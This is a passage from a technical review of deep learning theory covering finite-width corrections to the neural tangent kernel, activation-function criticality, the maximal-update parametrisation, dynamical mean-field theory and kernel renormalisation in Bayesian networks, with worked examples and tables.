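In the wide network, G varies by about 21% between random draws, and the first correction captures nearly all of this variation. In the narrow network, the first correction is too small by a factor of eleven. The standard deviation of G there is more than six times its mean. Because G is a product of about a hundred random factors, it is only about a seventh of the mean in a typical draw but very large in a few. Roberts and Yaida describe such networks as useless in practice because the signal blows up for some initial weights, fades for others, and rarely stays at a reasonable size.

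Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the tangent kernel fluctuates in the same way. For fully connected ReLU networks at initialisation,

E[Θ(x, x)²] / E[Θ(x, x)]² ≃ exp(5L/N)

where ≃ means equality up to constant factors that do not depend on L or N. The exponential is what L multiplications by 1 + 5/N produce. If L and N both go to infinity with a fixed ratio, the kernel stays random, so a network can have infinitely many neurons per layer and still not have the deterministic kernel of the lazy limit. The theorem also has a universal side. It holds for any weight distribution that has a density, is symmetric around zero and has a finite fourth moment, once the variance is set to the standard value.

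Hanin and Nica then considered how far the kernel moves in the first step of training on a single example with squared error. Per unit of learning rate, the average relative change in Θ(x, x) is

(L²/(N n₀)) · exp(5L/N)

again up to constants, where n₀ is the number of input coordinates. The extra factor of L is less important than it looks. The average kernel grows in proportion to depth, so a stable learning rate has to shrink roughly as 1/L, and the change per step then goes as L/N. For the two networks in the table, with the learning rate adjusted in this way, the formula gives a change several thousand times larger in the narrow network than in the wide one. The unknown constants make that comparison rough.

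A large change in the kernel does not necessarily mean that the network has learned anything useful. Hanin and Nica cite earlier proofs that gradient training of plain ReLU networks is numerically unstable unless L/N is fairly small. They conjecture that there is a regime of "weak feature learning" in which L and N are both large and L/N is small but not zero, so the network is stable enough to train and its kernel can still respond to the data.

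Roberts and Yaida centre their theory on this regime. A network with L/N → 0 is not really deep in their terms, however many layers it has, because its neurons do not interact. They call a network effectively deep when the ratio is small but positive, and overly deep when it is large. They use information theory to estimate the optimal ratio, and find that residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, shift the optimum towards deeper networks.

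### Criticality and classes of activation function

All of this assumes a well-chosen C_W. In a linear network, each layer multiplies the mean of G by C_W. Over 100 layers, C_W = 1.1 multiplies it by nearly 14,000, and C_W = 0.9 reduces it to about 0.003% of its starting value. The signal keeps its size only at C_W = 1. Roberts and Yaida call this setting critical, by analogy with a magnet at its critical temperature.

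With a nonlinear activation function there are two ways to lose information, and each has its own growth factor. Let K be the variance of the preactivations at infinite width. Then

χ∥ = C_W E[h σ(h) σ̇(h)] / K

χ⊥ = C_W E[σ̇(h)²]

where h is Gaussian with variance K. Passing through a layer multiplies a small difference in size between two signals by χ∥, and it multiplies the squared distance between two nearby signals of equal size by χ⊥. If χ⊥ is below 1, similar inputs become indistinguishable as depth increases, and theorists call this the ordered phase. If χ⊥ is above 1, small differences between inputs grow until nearby inputs look unrelated, which is the chaotic phase. The boundary is χ⊥ = 1. For tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, the boundary is a line in the plane of C_W and C_b, the variance of the biases.

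Roberts and Yaida also require χ∥ = 1. For ReLU, σ̇ is 1 on half of the distribution and 0 on the other half, so both factors equal C_W/2 and the critical setting is C_W = 2 with no biases. For tanh, the second condition leaves only the endpoint of the line, at C_W = 1 and C_b = 0. Near zero, tanh(h) ≈ h − h³/3, so each layer takes K to about K − 2K². After ℓ layers, K is close to 1/(2ℓ), which is about 0.01 at layer 50. This decay is slower than the exponential decay away from the critical point.

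These two behaviours define universality classes. Linear units, ReLU and leaky ReLU (which has a small slope instead of zero for negative h) belong to the scale-invariant class, in which multiplying the preactivation by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, and K stays constant at criticality. Tanh and sine belong to a class whose fixed point is K = 0. Their cubic terms differ, so K falls as 1/(2ℓ) for tanh and as 1/ℓ for sine, with the same exponent but different prefactors, as with magnets at their critical points. Solving Yaida's recursion gives a relative variance of G of about (2/3)L/N for both functions. In the scale-invariant class, the coefficient varies between 2 and 5, depending on the slope for negative h.

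Some popular activation functions fit neither class. Roberts and Yaida put GELU and SWISH, two smooth relatives of ReLU, in "half-stable" classes, whose fixed points attract the signal from one side and repel it from the other. Sigmoid and softplus have no critical setting.

In RG terms, an error in C_W is relevant because its effect grows exponentially with depth. The fifth-order term of tanh is irrelevant because higher powers of h fade faster than lower ones as K shrinks. This is real universality, with calculable exponents. But it concerns how signals pass through random networks, and networks with activation functions in the same class may learn different features during training.

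### Regression with an average of two kernels

Roberts and Yaida describe training by expanding the network's function around its initial weights, as in the lazy regime, but they keep the second derivative as well as the first. This gives a minimal model of feature learning, in which the function's gradient, and therefore the kernel, changes as the weights move.

Suppose the weights go from θ₀ to θ*. For a quadratic function the gradient changes linearly along the straight line between them, so the total change in the function is the displacement multiplied by the average of the gradients at the two ends:

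f(x; θ*) − f(x; θ₀) = (θ* − θ₀) · ½[∇f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ*)]

This is exact. The model therefore acts like a linear model whose features are halfway between the initial ones and the learned ones. Roberts and Yaida show that, when the quadratic term is small, its prediction is also a kernel regression with the averaged kernel

K_avg = ½(K_initial + K_trained)

and that the error is of second order in the size of the quadratic term. The difference between the trained and the initial kernel is proportional to the correct outputs y in the training data.

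A model with one weight, f(x; w) = wx + 0.1(wx)², illustrates why the average is the right choice. The weight starts at 0, and the model is trained on a single example with input 1 and correct output 1. Training brings w to about 0.916, and the model then outputs 2.17 at x = 2. The initial gradient is x, so the initial kernel is xx′. Regression with this kernel predicts 2 at x = 2, which is too low because it leaves out the change in the features. The gradient after training is x + 0.2wx², and regression with the trained kernel predicts 2.31, which is too high because it uses the final features for the whole of training. The averaged kernel predicts 2.18.

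The formula applies to real networks only with qualifications that Roberts and Yaida provide. They derive it for a model that goes directly to its optimum, and gradient descent on the same model gives a different expression that contains the learning rate. A finite-width network also needs a cubic term at order 1/N, which allows the second derivatives to change during training too. The averaged kernel therefore describes the mechanism of feature learning but does not give the complete first-order prediction. Roberts and Yaida report checking all their formulas numerically but chose not to print the plots.

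Roberts and Yaida find that the trained distribution at infinite width does not depend on the details of the learning algorithm. The first correction, which contains feature learning, makes the distribution depend on those details and therefore less universal.

### Feynman diagrams for the tangent kernel

The full correction is laborious to calculate because it requires the joint statistics of the preactivations, the tangent kernel and several higher derivatives, each with its own layer-by-layer recursion. In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2026) use Feynman diagrams, a shorthand from particle physics for the same kind of algebra.

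The change in a statistic from one layer to the next can be calculated by summing diagrams. Each diagram has a solid line for each preactivation and a pair of dotted lines for each fluctuation of the tangent kernel. The lines meet at junctions, and each junction contributes a factor of 1/N. A white blob represents a Gaussian average over a neuron in the previous layer. Fixed rules determine which lines may join, and adding up all permitted diagrams of order 1/N gives the recursion for the statistic.

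One of these statistics measures how the preactivations and the kernel vary together, and it can be computed from only two diagrams. In the first, both junctions connect to the same neuron in the previous layer. There are N such neurons and two factors of 1/N, so the total is 1/N. In the second, the junctions connect to two different neurons. The roughly N² pairs cancel both factors of 1/N, but different neurons are correlated only at order 1/N, so the total is again 1/N. The first diagram represents the fluctuation that the layer adds, and the second represents the fluctuation carried over from earlier layers, as in Yaida's recursion.

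Guillen and colleagues use five diagrams to derive a recursion for the first correction to the average tangent kernel, which they believe is new. They also prove that if the infinite-width NNGP kernel is critical, every statistic that involves the tangent kernel is critical to all orders in 1/N. A designer can therefore choose C_W from the infinite-width theory without adjusting it for finite width.

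Another theorem is that, for scale-invariant activation functions, the average of Θ(x, x) exactly equals its infinite-width value at any width. Hanin and Nica had already found this for ReLU. It is compatible with the exponential fluctuations they found, because individual networks can still be far from the average.

Guillen and colleagues checked their results against randomly drawn networks:

- In a four-layer GELU network, the corrected kernels for pairs of different inputs followed the sampled averages closely at widths above about 20. The infinite-width kernels were visibly off at small widths. The samples comprised a million networks for the NNGP kernel and 100,000 for the tangent kernel.
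- In ReLU networks of width 200 and up to 30 layers, the average tangent kernel grew linearly with depth at C_W = 2, exponentially above that value, and decayed below it.
- Five million draws of a four-layer ReLU network showed no correction to the average kernel of an input with itself. For two different inputs there was a correction, and it shrank as the width increased.

The agreement is good evidence that the algebra is correct, since these formulas are long and an error would show up as a mismatch. But L/N did not exceed about 0.2 in the first two comparisons, and all three measure networks at initialisation, so none tests a prediction about a trained network. The method also covers only fully connected networks so far, though Guillen and colleagues see no obstacle in principle to extending it.

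### Where the expansion stops working

Critics can object that the expansion is reliable only when the depth-to-width ratio L/N is small and training stays near the lazy regime, so it may describe only networks that the Gaussian limit already approximates well.

The theory has a good answer on depth and width. When L/N is large, the fluctuations that make the expansion useless also make the network's signal explode or vanish, and people who build networks already avoid that region for their own reasons. Hanin and Nica note that typical convolutional networks are much wider than they are deep, and residual connections extend the usable range. The proofs and most of the calculations are for plain fully connected networks, so the answer is less secure for other architectures.

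The restriction to nearly lazy training is a more serious limitation. In the network with 10 layers of width 1,000, the expansion parameter is 0.01, and the first correction is meant to be a small adjustment to the initial kernel. If training changes that kernel by an amount comparable to the kernel itself, the first correction cannot be trusted. Adding the higher terms that Roberts and Yaida's method systematically produces may not help, because the series assumes that the change is small. Hanin and Nica acknowledge that finite networks trained with large initial learning rates often outperform the infinite-width kernel.

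L/N also doesn't account for the size of the dataset, P. Yaida's expansion takes N to be large while holding the inputs fixed, and the correction to the prediction contains sums over the training examples. If P is much larger than N, those sums could be large even when L/N is tiny.

The theory can be tested by measuring how far the kernel moves. At a fixed depth, with the same data and the standard scaling of weights and learning rate, doubling the width should halve that movement. If the kernel moves just as far in the wider network, feature learning is not a 1/N effect, and no calculation of p₁ will describe it.

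## View 2: infinite width with learned features

Whether the kernel's movement halves each time the width N doubles depends on how the weights and the learning rate scale with N. Under a different scaling, the kernel moves just as far at every width, even an infinite one. On this view, the features froze because of the factor 1/√N in front of the output, not because the width was infinite.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) traces feature learning at infinite width back to the two-layer "mean-field networks" of Mei and colleagues. It adds that researchers now widely accept that infinitely wide networks can learn features.

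### The two-layer network with a smaller output

Divide the output by N instead of √N, and multiply the learning rate by N to compensate:

f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x)

The weights still start as standard normal variables. The derivative of f with respect to any one weight now has a factor of 1/N, which the larger learning rate cancels, so training moves each neuron by order 1. With N = 10,000, a neuron moves by about 1, compared with 0.01 in the lazy network. The output adds up N of these movements, each multiplied by 1/N, so it changes by order 1 as before. The tangent kernel is still an average over neurons, but every term in the average now changes by order 1, so the kernel does too.

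The network's initial output also differs from the lazy network's. A sum of N random terms has a typical size of √N, so dividing it by N leaves 1/√N, or about 0.01 at this width. At infinite width the network starts from exactly zero, whereas the lazy network starts from a random function of order 1.

One case is simple enough to solve exactly. Take σ(h) = h, a single input coordinate, and one training example with input 1 and correct output 1. Set the output prefactor to 1/(γ₀N) and the learning rate to γ₀²N, where the number γ₀ is the feature-learning strength. Choosing γ₀ = 1 gives the mean-field scaling, and γ₀ = 1/√N gives back the lazy one. If Θ includes the learning rate's factor of γ₀²N, gradient flow at large width reduces to two equations:

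df/dt = Θ(1 − f)

dΘ/dt = 4γ₀² f(1 − f)

Training starts at f = 0 and Θ = 2. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives Θ² = 4 + 4γ₀²f², so the kernel ends at 2√(1 + γ₀²) when the output reaches 1.

| Feature-learning strength γ₀ | Kernel before training | Kernel after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (lazy scaling at N = 10,000) | 2 | 2.0001 | 0.005% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 2.09 | 4.4% |
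| 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 41% |
| 3 | 2 | 6.32 | 216% |

The width appears nowhere in the two equations except through γ₀. A lazy network is one whose γ₀ shrinks as the network gets wider.

### Deep networks and the maximal-update parametrisation

In a deep network, the weights between two hidden layers form an N × N matrix, and dividing the output by N does not determine how large those weights should be. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) considered every scheme in which each layer's initial weights and the learning rate scale as powers of N. They looked for those in which training changes every layer's activations by order 1 without any quantity diverging as N grows.

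Their solution depends on the difference between random sums and aligned ones. A hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of N incoming activations of order 1. The initial weights have random signs, so most of the sum cancels, and weights of size 1/√N produce a preactivation of order 1. Training changes each weight in proportion to its incoming activation, so when a similar input arrives again, all N changes shift the sum in the same direction instead of cancelling. They must therefore be of size 1/N to shift the preactivation by order 1.

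The output weights must also start smaller. If every neuron in the last hidden layer moves by order 1 in the direction that helps, output weights of size 1/√N change the output by N × 1/√N = √N, which diverges. The lazy scaling has output weights of this size, and it avoids the divergence only because its neurons barely move. Yang and Hu start the output weights at 1/N instead. They call the result the maximal-update parametrisation (μP). Its exponents imply the following sizes, next to those of the lazy scaling:

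| Weights | Lazy: at the start | Lazy: change in training | μP: at the start | μP: change in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first layer | 1 | 1/√N | 1 | 1 |
| Between hidden layers | 1/√N | 1/N^(3/2) | 1/√N | 1/N |
| Last hidden layer to output | 1/√N | 1/N | 1/N | 1/N |

At width N = 10,000, a weight between two hidden layers starts at about 0.01 and changes by about 0.0001 under μP. The network's features change completely even though the weight changes by only about 1%, so small changes in individual weights do not imply lazy training.

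*Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) explains that "maximal" means that making any layer's multiplier scale with a higher power of N would cause the activations or their updates to diverge. Earlier attempts to extend mean-field scaling to deep networks made the scale too small. Some of them initialized the hidden weights at 1/N, where the random sum shrinks to 1/√N and the signal dies out from layer to layer.

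Networks with PyTorch's default scaling also stay in the lazy regime. Yang and Hu show that the learning rate must shrink as 1/N to keep the output from diverging, and that the infinite-width network then trains with a fixed kernel. In their experiments with ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, the largest usable learning rate fell as 1/N under the default scaling and stayed constant under μP.

They also prove that every scheme in the family that is stable and changes the output either learns features in the infinite-width limit or reduces to gradient descent with a fixed kernel. If the activations of the last hidden layer change by an amount of order N^(−r), the first case occurs when r = 0 and the second when r is positive. The proof covers tanh and smooth versions of ReLU. A linear network in which only the first layer trains is an exception, because it learns features and also follows gradient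 descent with a fixed kernel. A model that adds a quadratic term to the lazy dynamics, as Roberts and Yaida's does, can still describe finite networks, but it is not the infinite-width limit of any scaling in the family.

Engineers commonly train a network on one large task and reuse its features on another, but the theorem implies that this pretraining achieves nothing in the lazy limit, because the features never change. Yang and Hu tested this with Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from text. In the lazy limit, the vectors were essentially random. Under μP, the vectors for American cities and states separated into groups, more cleanly as the width grew. The infinite-width μP network also solved word analogies better than the lazy kernel or any finite network they tried, and the finite networks approached its performance as they widened. Results showed the same pattern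 on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters that a model must classify from a handful of examples.

### Equations for a kernel that moves

In the linear example, two equations for f and Θ replaced all 2N weights. Bordelon and Pehlevan extended this reduction to nonlinear and deep networks in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022). Their method, dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), comes from the physics of spin glasses, which are magnets with random forces between atoms.

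With one hidden layer the idea is fairly simple. Under gradient flow, a neuron with initial weights w(0) and a(0) obeys

h(x, t) = w(0)·x + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ Σ_ν Δ_ν(s) g(x_ν, s) (x_ν·x) ds

a(t) = a(0) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ Σ_ν Δ_ν(s) σ(h(x_ν, s)) ds

Here h is the neuron's preactivation, Δ_ν = y_ν − f(x_ν) is the remaining error on training example ν, and g = a σ̇(h) measures how strongly the output depends on h. Other neurons enter these equations only through the errors. At infinite width the output is an average over the random initial weights,

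f(x, t) = (1/γ₀) E[a(t) σ(h(x, t))]

and the system is closed. The errors determine how a typical neuron moves, and the average over typical neurons determines the errors.

A deeper network has such a pair of equations for each layer. In place of the fixed product x_ν·x stands the kernel of the layer below, which itself changes during training. The theory solves for two kernels per layer:

Φ(x, t; x′, s) = E[σ(h(x, t)) σ(h(x′, s))]

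G(x, t; x′, s) = E[g(x, t) g(x′, s)]

Φ compares the activations for two inputs, and G compares the gradients. Both depend on two times, t and s, because the preactivation at time t contains every earlier update. The tangent kernel at time t is a sum over layers of the product of G in one layer and Φ in the layer below. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes each neuron as receiving a random Gaussian signal plus a term that depends on its own past, so the full solution also needs response functions, which measure how a disturbance at one time affects the neuron later.

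The equations have no closed-form solution in general, so Bordelon and Pehlevan solve them iteratively. They guess the kernels, draw a large sample of random neurons for each layer, follow each neuron through training with the guessed kernels, and average the results to get new kernels. They repeat this until the kernels stop changing. For P examples and T time steps, each kernel is a PT × PT matrix, which has 100 million entries for 100 examples and 100 steps. The computation grows as P³T³, so doubling the number of examples multiplies the work by eight.

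Bordelon and Pehlevan found that their theory agrees almost perfectly with real networks at widths of about 500 and above. They say their derivation is not fully rigorous, but it gives the same limit that Yang and Hu derived rigorously.

### A kernel machine after all

Lazy networks are attractive because their final predictions have a closed form. According to *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025), this is also true in two settings where the kernel changes during training. The trained network is again a kernel machine, with a kernel that depends on the data.

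The first setting is gradient flow with weight decay, a constant pull of strength ρ on all weights towards zero. Suppose that multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by cᵐ. For a ReLU network without biases, m is the number of layers of weights. The outputs then follow

df(x)/dt = Σ_ν Θ(x, x_ν) Δ_ν − mρ f(x)

When training comes to rest, the left-hand side is zero. Solving for f gives the first predictor:

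f(x₀) = Θ_final(x₀, ·)(Θ_final + mρI)⁻¹ y

This is the kernel-regression formula of the lazy limit, with Θ_final as the kernel and ridge κ = mρ. Lauditi and colleagues call this kernel the adaptive neural tangent kernel (aNTK). The same algebra also applies to a finite network trained to convergence. At infinite width, however, Θ_final no longer depends on the random draw of the weights, and DMFT can calculate it without training a network.

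A simple check is a two-layer ReLU network with a single training example, again with input and correct output 1. Lauditi and colleagues find that the mean squared preactivation settles at γ₀ − ρ. For γ₀ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, this is 0.9, and the final tangent kernel is 1.8. With a ridge of 0.2, the predictor returns 1.8/(1.8 + 0.2) = 0.9, or 90% of the target. If γ₀ is smaller than ρ, weight decay drives the output to zero, as it also does in an infinitely wide lazy network trained for long enough.

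Without weight decay, the formula fails because the final prediction contains contributions from all the kernels the network had during training, much as Roberts and Yaida's averaged kernel contains the initial one. Weight decay makes the earlier contributions shrink exponentially fast.

The second setting is the noisy training with weight decay that leads to the NNGP kernel in the lazy limit. If the noise has temperature τ, the weights at equilibrium follow the distribution

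p(θ) ∝ exp[ −(γ₀²N/τ) · loss − (ρ/2)‖θ‖² ]

which has a Bayesian reading, with weight decay as the prior and the loss as the evidence. The factor N is essential. Without it the prior would overwhelm a fixed number of examples as the width grows, and the kernel would be lazy again. For squared error the second predictor is

f(x₀) = Φ_final(x₀, ·)(Φ_final + κI)⁻¹ y, with κ = ρτ

where Φ_final is the kernel of activations in the last hidden layer. Lauditi and colleagues call it the adaptive neural Bayesian kernel (aNBK). They obtain it from a min-max problem over the kernels of all layers. For one hidden layer and ρ = 1, their equations give the distribution of a neuron's preactivations h on the training inputs:

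p(h) ∝ exp[ −½ hᵀK₀⁻¹h + ½ γ₀² (v·σ(h))² ], with v = (Φ_final + κI)⁻¹ y

K₀ is the matrix of inner products between the inputs. The first term is the Gaussian of the lazy limit. The vector v is proportional to the error that remains on the training examples, so the second term makes neurons more common if their activations correlate with that error. Setting γ₀ = 0 removes the second term.

In deep linear networks, this builds up from layer to layer. If the inner products between different training inputs are zero, the kernel's size in the direction of the correct outputs starts at 1 and grows by the same factor at each layer, whereas in a lazy network it would stay at 1. With eight hidden layers, γ₀ = 4 and vanishing noise, solving the equations of Lauditi and colleagues gives a factor of about 1.53, so the last kernel is about 30 times larger in the useful direction than in any other.

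Most of their experiments use photographs from CIFAR-10:

- **Both predictors against trained networks.** With 300 images from two classes, the two formulas closely matched two-layer networks of width 5,000. Gradient flow without weight decay departed from the kernel formula, as expected.
- **Adaptive against lazy kernels.** On aeroplanes versus cars, with γ₀ = 0.3, both adaptive kernels reached a lower test loss than the lazy one once there were enough examples. At small P there was a narrow range in which the lazy kernel did better, because learning features from very little data led to overfitting.
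- **Five hidden layers.** In a ReLU network trained with noise on 1,000 images, the last layer's kernel aligned with the correct outputs first as γ₀ increased, and earlier layers followed.
- **Convolutional networks.** The theory tracked networks of width 1,028 closely, and at large P the convolutional version beat the fully connected one at the same γ₀.

The five-layer result is weaker evidence than it looks, and the two-layer comparisons are more convincing. To speed up convergence, Lauditi and colleagues started the solver from the trained network's own kernels with some noise added. The solver returned to those kernels, so they are a stable solution of the equations, but this is no evidence that it would have reached them without starting nearby.

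### What wide networks share, and how they scatter around it

Universality here concerns the learned features. Two networks of different large widths, with the same architecture, data and γ₀, pass through the same sequence of kernels and make the same predictions throughout training. Bordelon and Pehlevan saw this in convolutional networks of widths 250 and 500. The match is between distributions of neurons, and no particular neuron in one network has a counterpart in the other.

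This universality holds across widths, but not across every detail of the set-up. Yang and Hu's method applies to practically any architecture, but each architecture has its own limit. Even the shape of the initial weight distribution can affect the trained network. Lauditi and colleagues trained a two-layer linear network with weight decay, starting from weights with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The error and the mean squared preactivation reached the predicted values, but the distribution of preactivations never became Gaussian. The limit is also not always unique. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes the infinite-width Bayesian network as, in general, a mixture of several self-consistent solutions, each with its own kernels.

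Finite networks scatter around the limit because their initial weights are a finite sample. *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) shows in theory and in experiments that the deviation falls as 1/√N, where N is the width. The deviation is about 10% at width 100 and 1% at width 10,000, up to a constant that depends on the task.

The size of this scatter is harder to calculate than in an untrained network because, as Bordelon and Pehlevan point out in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023), fluctuations in the predictions feed back into the kernels. If a network starts with a slightly large output by chance, its errors are smaller, so its features change less and its kernel ends up different. Earlier studies, including their own, left out this feedback.

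Roberts and Yaida expand in 1/N around the lazy limit, so the first correction has to supply all the feature learning. Lauditi and colleagues expand around the μP limit, where the leading term already contains the feature learning and the corrections describe mostly noise. They expect this noise to raise the test loss, so that wider networks generally perform better, whereas Yaida found cases in which a finite width predicted best.

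All of this holds at a fixed depth. *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) notes that μP prevents features from exploding as the width grows only for a given number of layers. A residual network adds up its layers' outputs, and the sum of L random contributions of order 1 is of order √L. Multiplying each contribution by 1/√L keeps the sum at order 1. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which this scaling, combined with μP, let networks keep learning features as both width and depth went to infinity.

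### The cost of solving it

The equations are exact at infinite width, but hardly anyone can solve them for a deep network on a realistic dataset. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 100 time steps, a single kernel would have 5 million rows and 5 million columns and fill about 100 terabytes. Lauditi and colleagues stop their comparisons at around 1,000 images, and training an ordinary network on those takes far less compute than solving the equations, so a critic could fairly call DMFT a very compute-intensive simulator. They also admit that the predictor is hard to interpret because the equations depend on the whole history of training.

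I think this objection counts more against DMFT as a calculating tool than against the limit. Researchers can use μP without solving the equations, and they can test whether networks of different widths agree by training them, for example to check whether a learning rate tuned on a narrow network also suits a wide one. The fixed-point formulas are also useful without a full solution, because they identify which kernel to measure in a trained network.

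It is less clear whether practical networks are wide enough. Agreement at widths of 500 to 5,000 is encouraging, but those networks learned from only a few hundred or a thousand examples. Like Yaida's expansion, the theory holds P fixed while N goes to infinity, and it also fixes the number of training steps. Lauditi and colleagues warn that when N is comparable to P, the kernels behave like random matrices whose eigenvalues differ substantially from those of the limit. In some Bayesian theories, P and N grow together and the average prediction stays the same as in the lazy limit. Lauditi and colleagues send N to infinity first and find that the average prediction changes.

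## View 3: data reshape the kernel at finite width

Lauditi and colleagues hold the number of examples P fixed while the width N goes to infinity. But Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues point out in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022) that realistic networks have more training examples than neurons in their widest layer. A third family of theories therefore sends P and N to infinity together with P/N fixed, which physicists call the proportional limit.

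The output keeps its usual factor of 1/√N, and training is again noisy gradient descent with weight decay, run to equilibrium. Lauditi and colleagues multiply the loss by N, but these theories do not, so the data can outweigh the prior and change the kernel noticeably only if P is comparable to N.

### One number for a linear network

The first solution was for deep linear networks, in which σ(h) = h. Such a network can compute only linear functions, but its output depends on products of weights, so training is still a nonlinear problem. Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, average over the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. Each step leaves a problem of the same form, with the kernel multiplied by a number. They call this kernel renormalisation, though "renormalisation" has a different meaning here than in an RG that removes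 kernel modes.

With one hidden layer there is a shorter route to their equation. Let hᵢ be the list of neuron i's preactivations on the P training inputs. For random weights with C_W = 1, these lists are independent Gaussian vectors whose covariance is K, the matrix of NNGP kernel values between training inputs. The network's outputs on the training set are

f = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢ hᵢ

Hold the output weights aᵢ fixed and redraw the hidden ones. Then f is exactly Gaussian, with covariance

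qK, where q = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ²

A finite linear network therefore behaves like an infinitely wide one whose kernel has a random overall scale q. Before training, q is close to 1, with a standard deviation of √(2/N). To find its value after training to zero error, multiply the probability of q under the prior by the probability that a network with that q outputs the correct labels y. At large N, these are proportional to

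exp[−(N/2)(q − log q)] and exp[−(P/2)(log q + r/q)], with r = yᵀK⁻¹y / P

The number r measures how unusual the labels are for a random network. It averages 1 if the labels are themselves the outputs of an infinitely wide random network, and it is larger if much of the target lies in modes with small eigenvalues. The most probable q minimises

q − log q + (P/N)(log q + r/q)

and setting the derivative to zero gives Li and Sompolinsky's self-consistent equation:

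1 − q = (P/N)(1 − r/q)

This is a quadratic equation in q with one positive solution:

q = ½ [1 − P/N + √((1 − P/N)² + 4(P/N)r)]

For P/N = 0.5 and r = 3, the square root is 2.5 and q is 1.5, so training enlarges the kernel by half.

| P/N | q for r = 0.12 | q for r = 1 | q for r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lazy limit) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |

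An expansion around the lazy limit would be inaccurate here. To first order in P/N, q is 1 + (P/N)(r − 1), which gives 2 instead of 1.5 in the worked example. For P/N = 2 and r = 0.12 it gives −0.76, but q is an average of squares and cannot be negative. One cannot detect this failure from Roberts and Yaida's L/N, because L/N does not depend on P.

At N = 1,000 and P = 500, the solution q = 1.5 is about eleven standard deviations from the typical value before training. In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) conclude that a good theory has to accurately describe the rare networks in the tail of the prior, because training selects from those.

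### The limits of rescaling

When the network fits the data exactly, q has no effect on its average prediction, K(x₀, ·)K⁻¹y, because q cancels between K and K⁻¹. However, q multiplies the variance of the predictions around that average, so finite width reduces the test error when r is below 1 and increases it when r is above 1.

With a ridge κ the average prediction does change, but only as if the ridge were κ/q. The learned share of a mode with eigenvalue λ becomes

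λ / (λ + κ/(qP))

so q = 1.5 is worth 50% more data, for every mode alike. A network facing the target with one important coordinate out of 1,000 still cannot favour that coordinate. In fact, an engineer could get the same predictions from an infinitely wide network by changing the variance of its output weights. Aiudi, Pacelli and colleagues (2023), in *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning*, conclude that no fully connected network with one hidden layer can beat a well-tuned infinitely wide one in this regime.

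In deep linear networks the rescaling is more useful. Li and Sompolinsky show that at finite P/N the layers' combined factor converges to a finite value as depth grows, if C_W(1 − P/N) < 1. For C_W = 1.1, P/N = 0.5 and r = 1, their formula gives a factor of about 1.2, compared with nearly 14,000 over 100 layers at infinite width. Training on enough data thus replaces some of the tuning that Roberts and Yaida require the designer to do.

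When P > N, the random hidden activations also span too few dimensions to fit P arbitrary labels, so the hidden weights have to change for the network to reach zero training error. Even so, q and the test error vary smoothly as P/N passes through 1.

### Nonlinear networks share the equation

Pacelli and colleagues extended the result to one hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function. The linear derivation uses the fact that any weighted sum of a neuron's activations over the training set is Gaussian. With a nonlinear σ the sum is no longer exactly Gaussian, but a generalised central limit theorem makes it nearly so if the number of terms, P, is large and the terms are not too strongly correlated. The same equation for q then follows, where K is now the NNGP kernel of the nonlinear activation function. Pacelli and colleagues conjecture that this is exact in the proportional limit for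 activation functions with zero mean, such as the error function.

This is universality of limits, because the activation function affects the predictions only through K, even though P/N is not small. Networks with the same K, labels and P/N should have the same error, but the argument does not imply that their individual neurons learn the same features.

To test the formula, Pacelli and colleagues trained networks with noisy gradient steps on two-class versions of CIFAR-10 and MNIST. As they varied N, the test error followed the theory, rising with width when r was below 1 and falling when r was above 1. The theory also predicts that reducing the variance of the output weights should lower the error at every width and eventually make it independent of width, and the experiments showed both effects. In deeper ReLU networks with P/N = 0.1, finite width helped only on MNIST and only below three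 layers, as the corresponding criterion predicted.

The step to several nonlinear layers is harder to justify. Li and Sompolinsky had simply put the ReLU kernel into their linear theory, and the predictions held for networks of modest depth. Baglioni and colleagues give a more systematic argument, though it still depends on an assumption. They treat the fluctuations of each layer's kernel as if they came from a linear network, so every layer contributes one factor:

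K_renormalised = q₁ q₂ … q_L × K_NNGP

In random networks of up to five hidden layers, sampled on CIFAR-10, MNIST and random inputs, the distribution of the product approached the predicted one as P and N grew. With about ten layers and a thousand examples, trained networks agreed well with the theory overall. Systematic deviations appeared when depth and dataset size were both large.

A single factor per layer is enough only for a network with one output. With several outputs, each factor becomes a matrix that mixes them.

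### Patch by patch in convolutional networks

A convolutional network applies the same small filter to every patch of an image. One filter and its responses make up a channel, and the number of channels takes the place of N. Let Kᵢⱼ(x, x′) be the kernel that compares patch i of one image with patch j of another. If there are n patches and vᵢ_c is the output weight for patch i in channel c, the argument that gave qK for a linear network now gives

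(1/n) Σᵢⱼ qᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ, where qᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ_c vᵢ_c vⱼ_c

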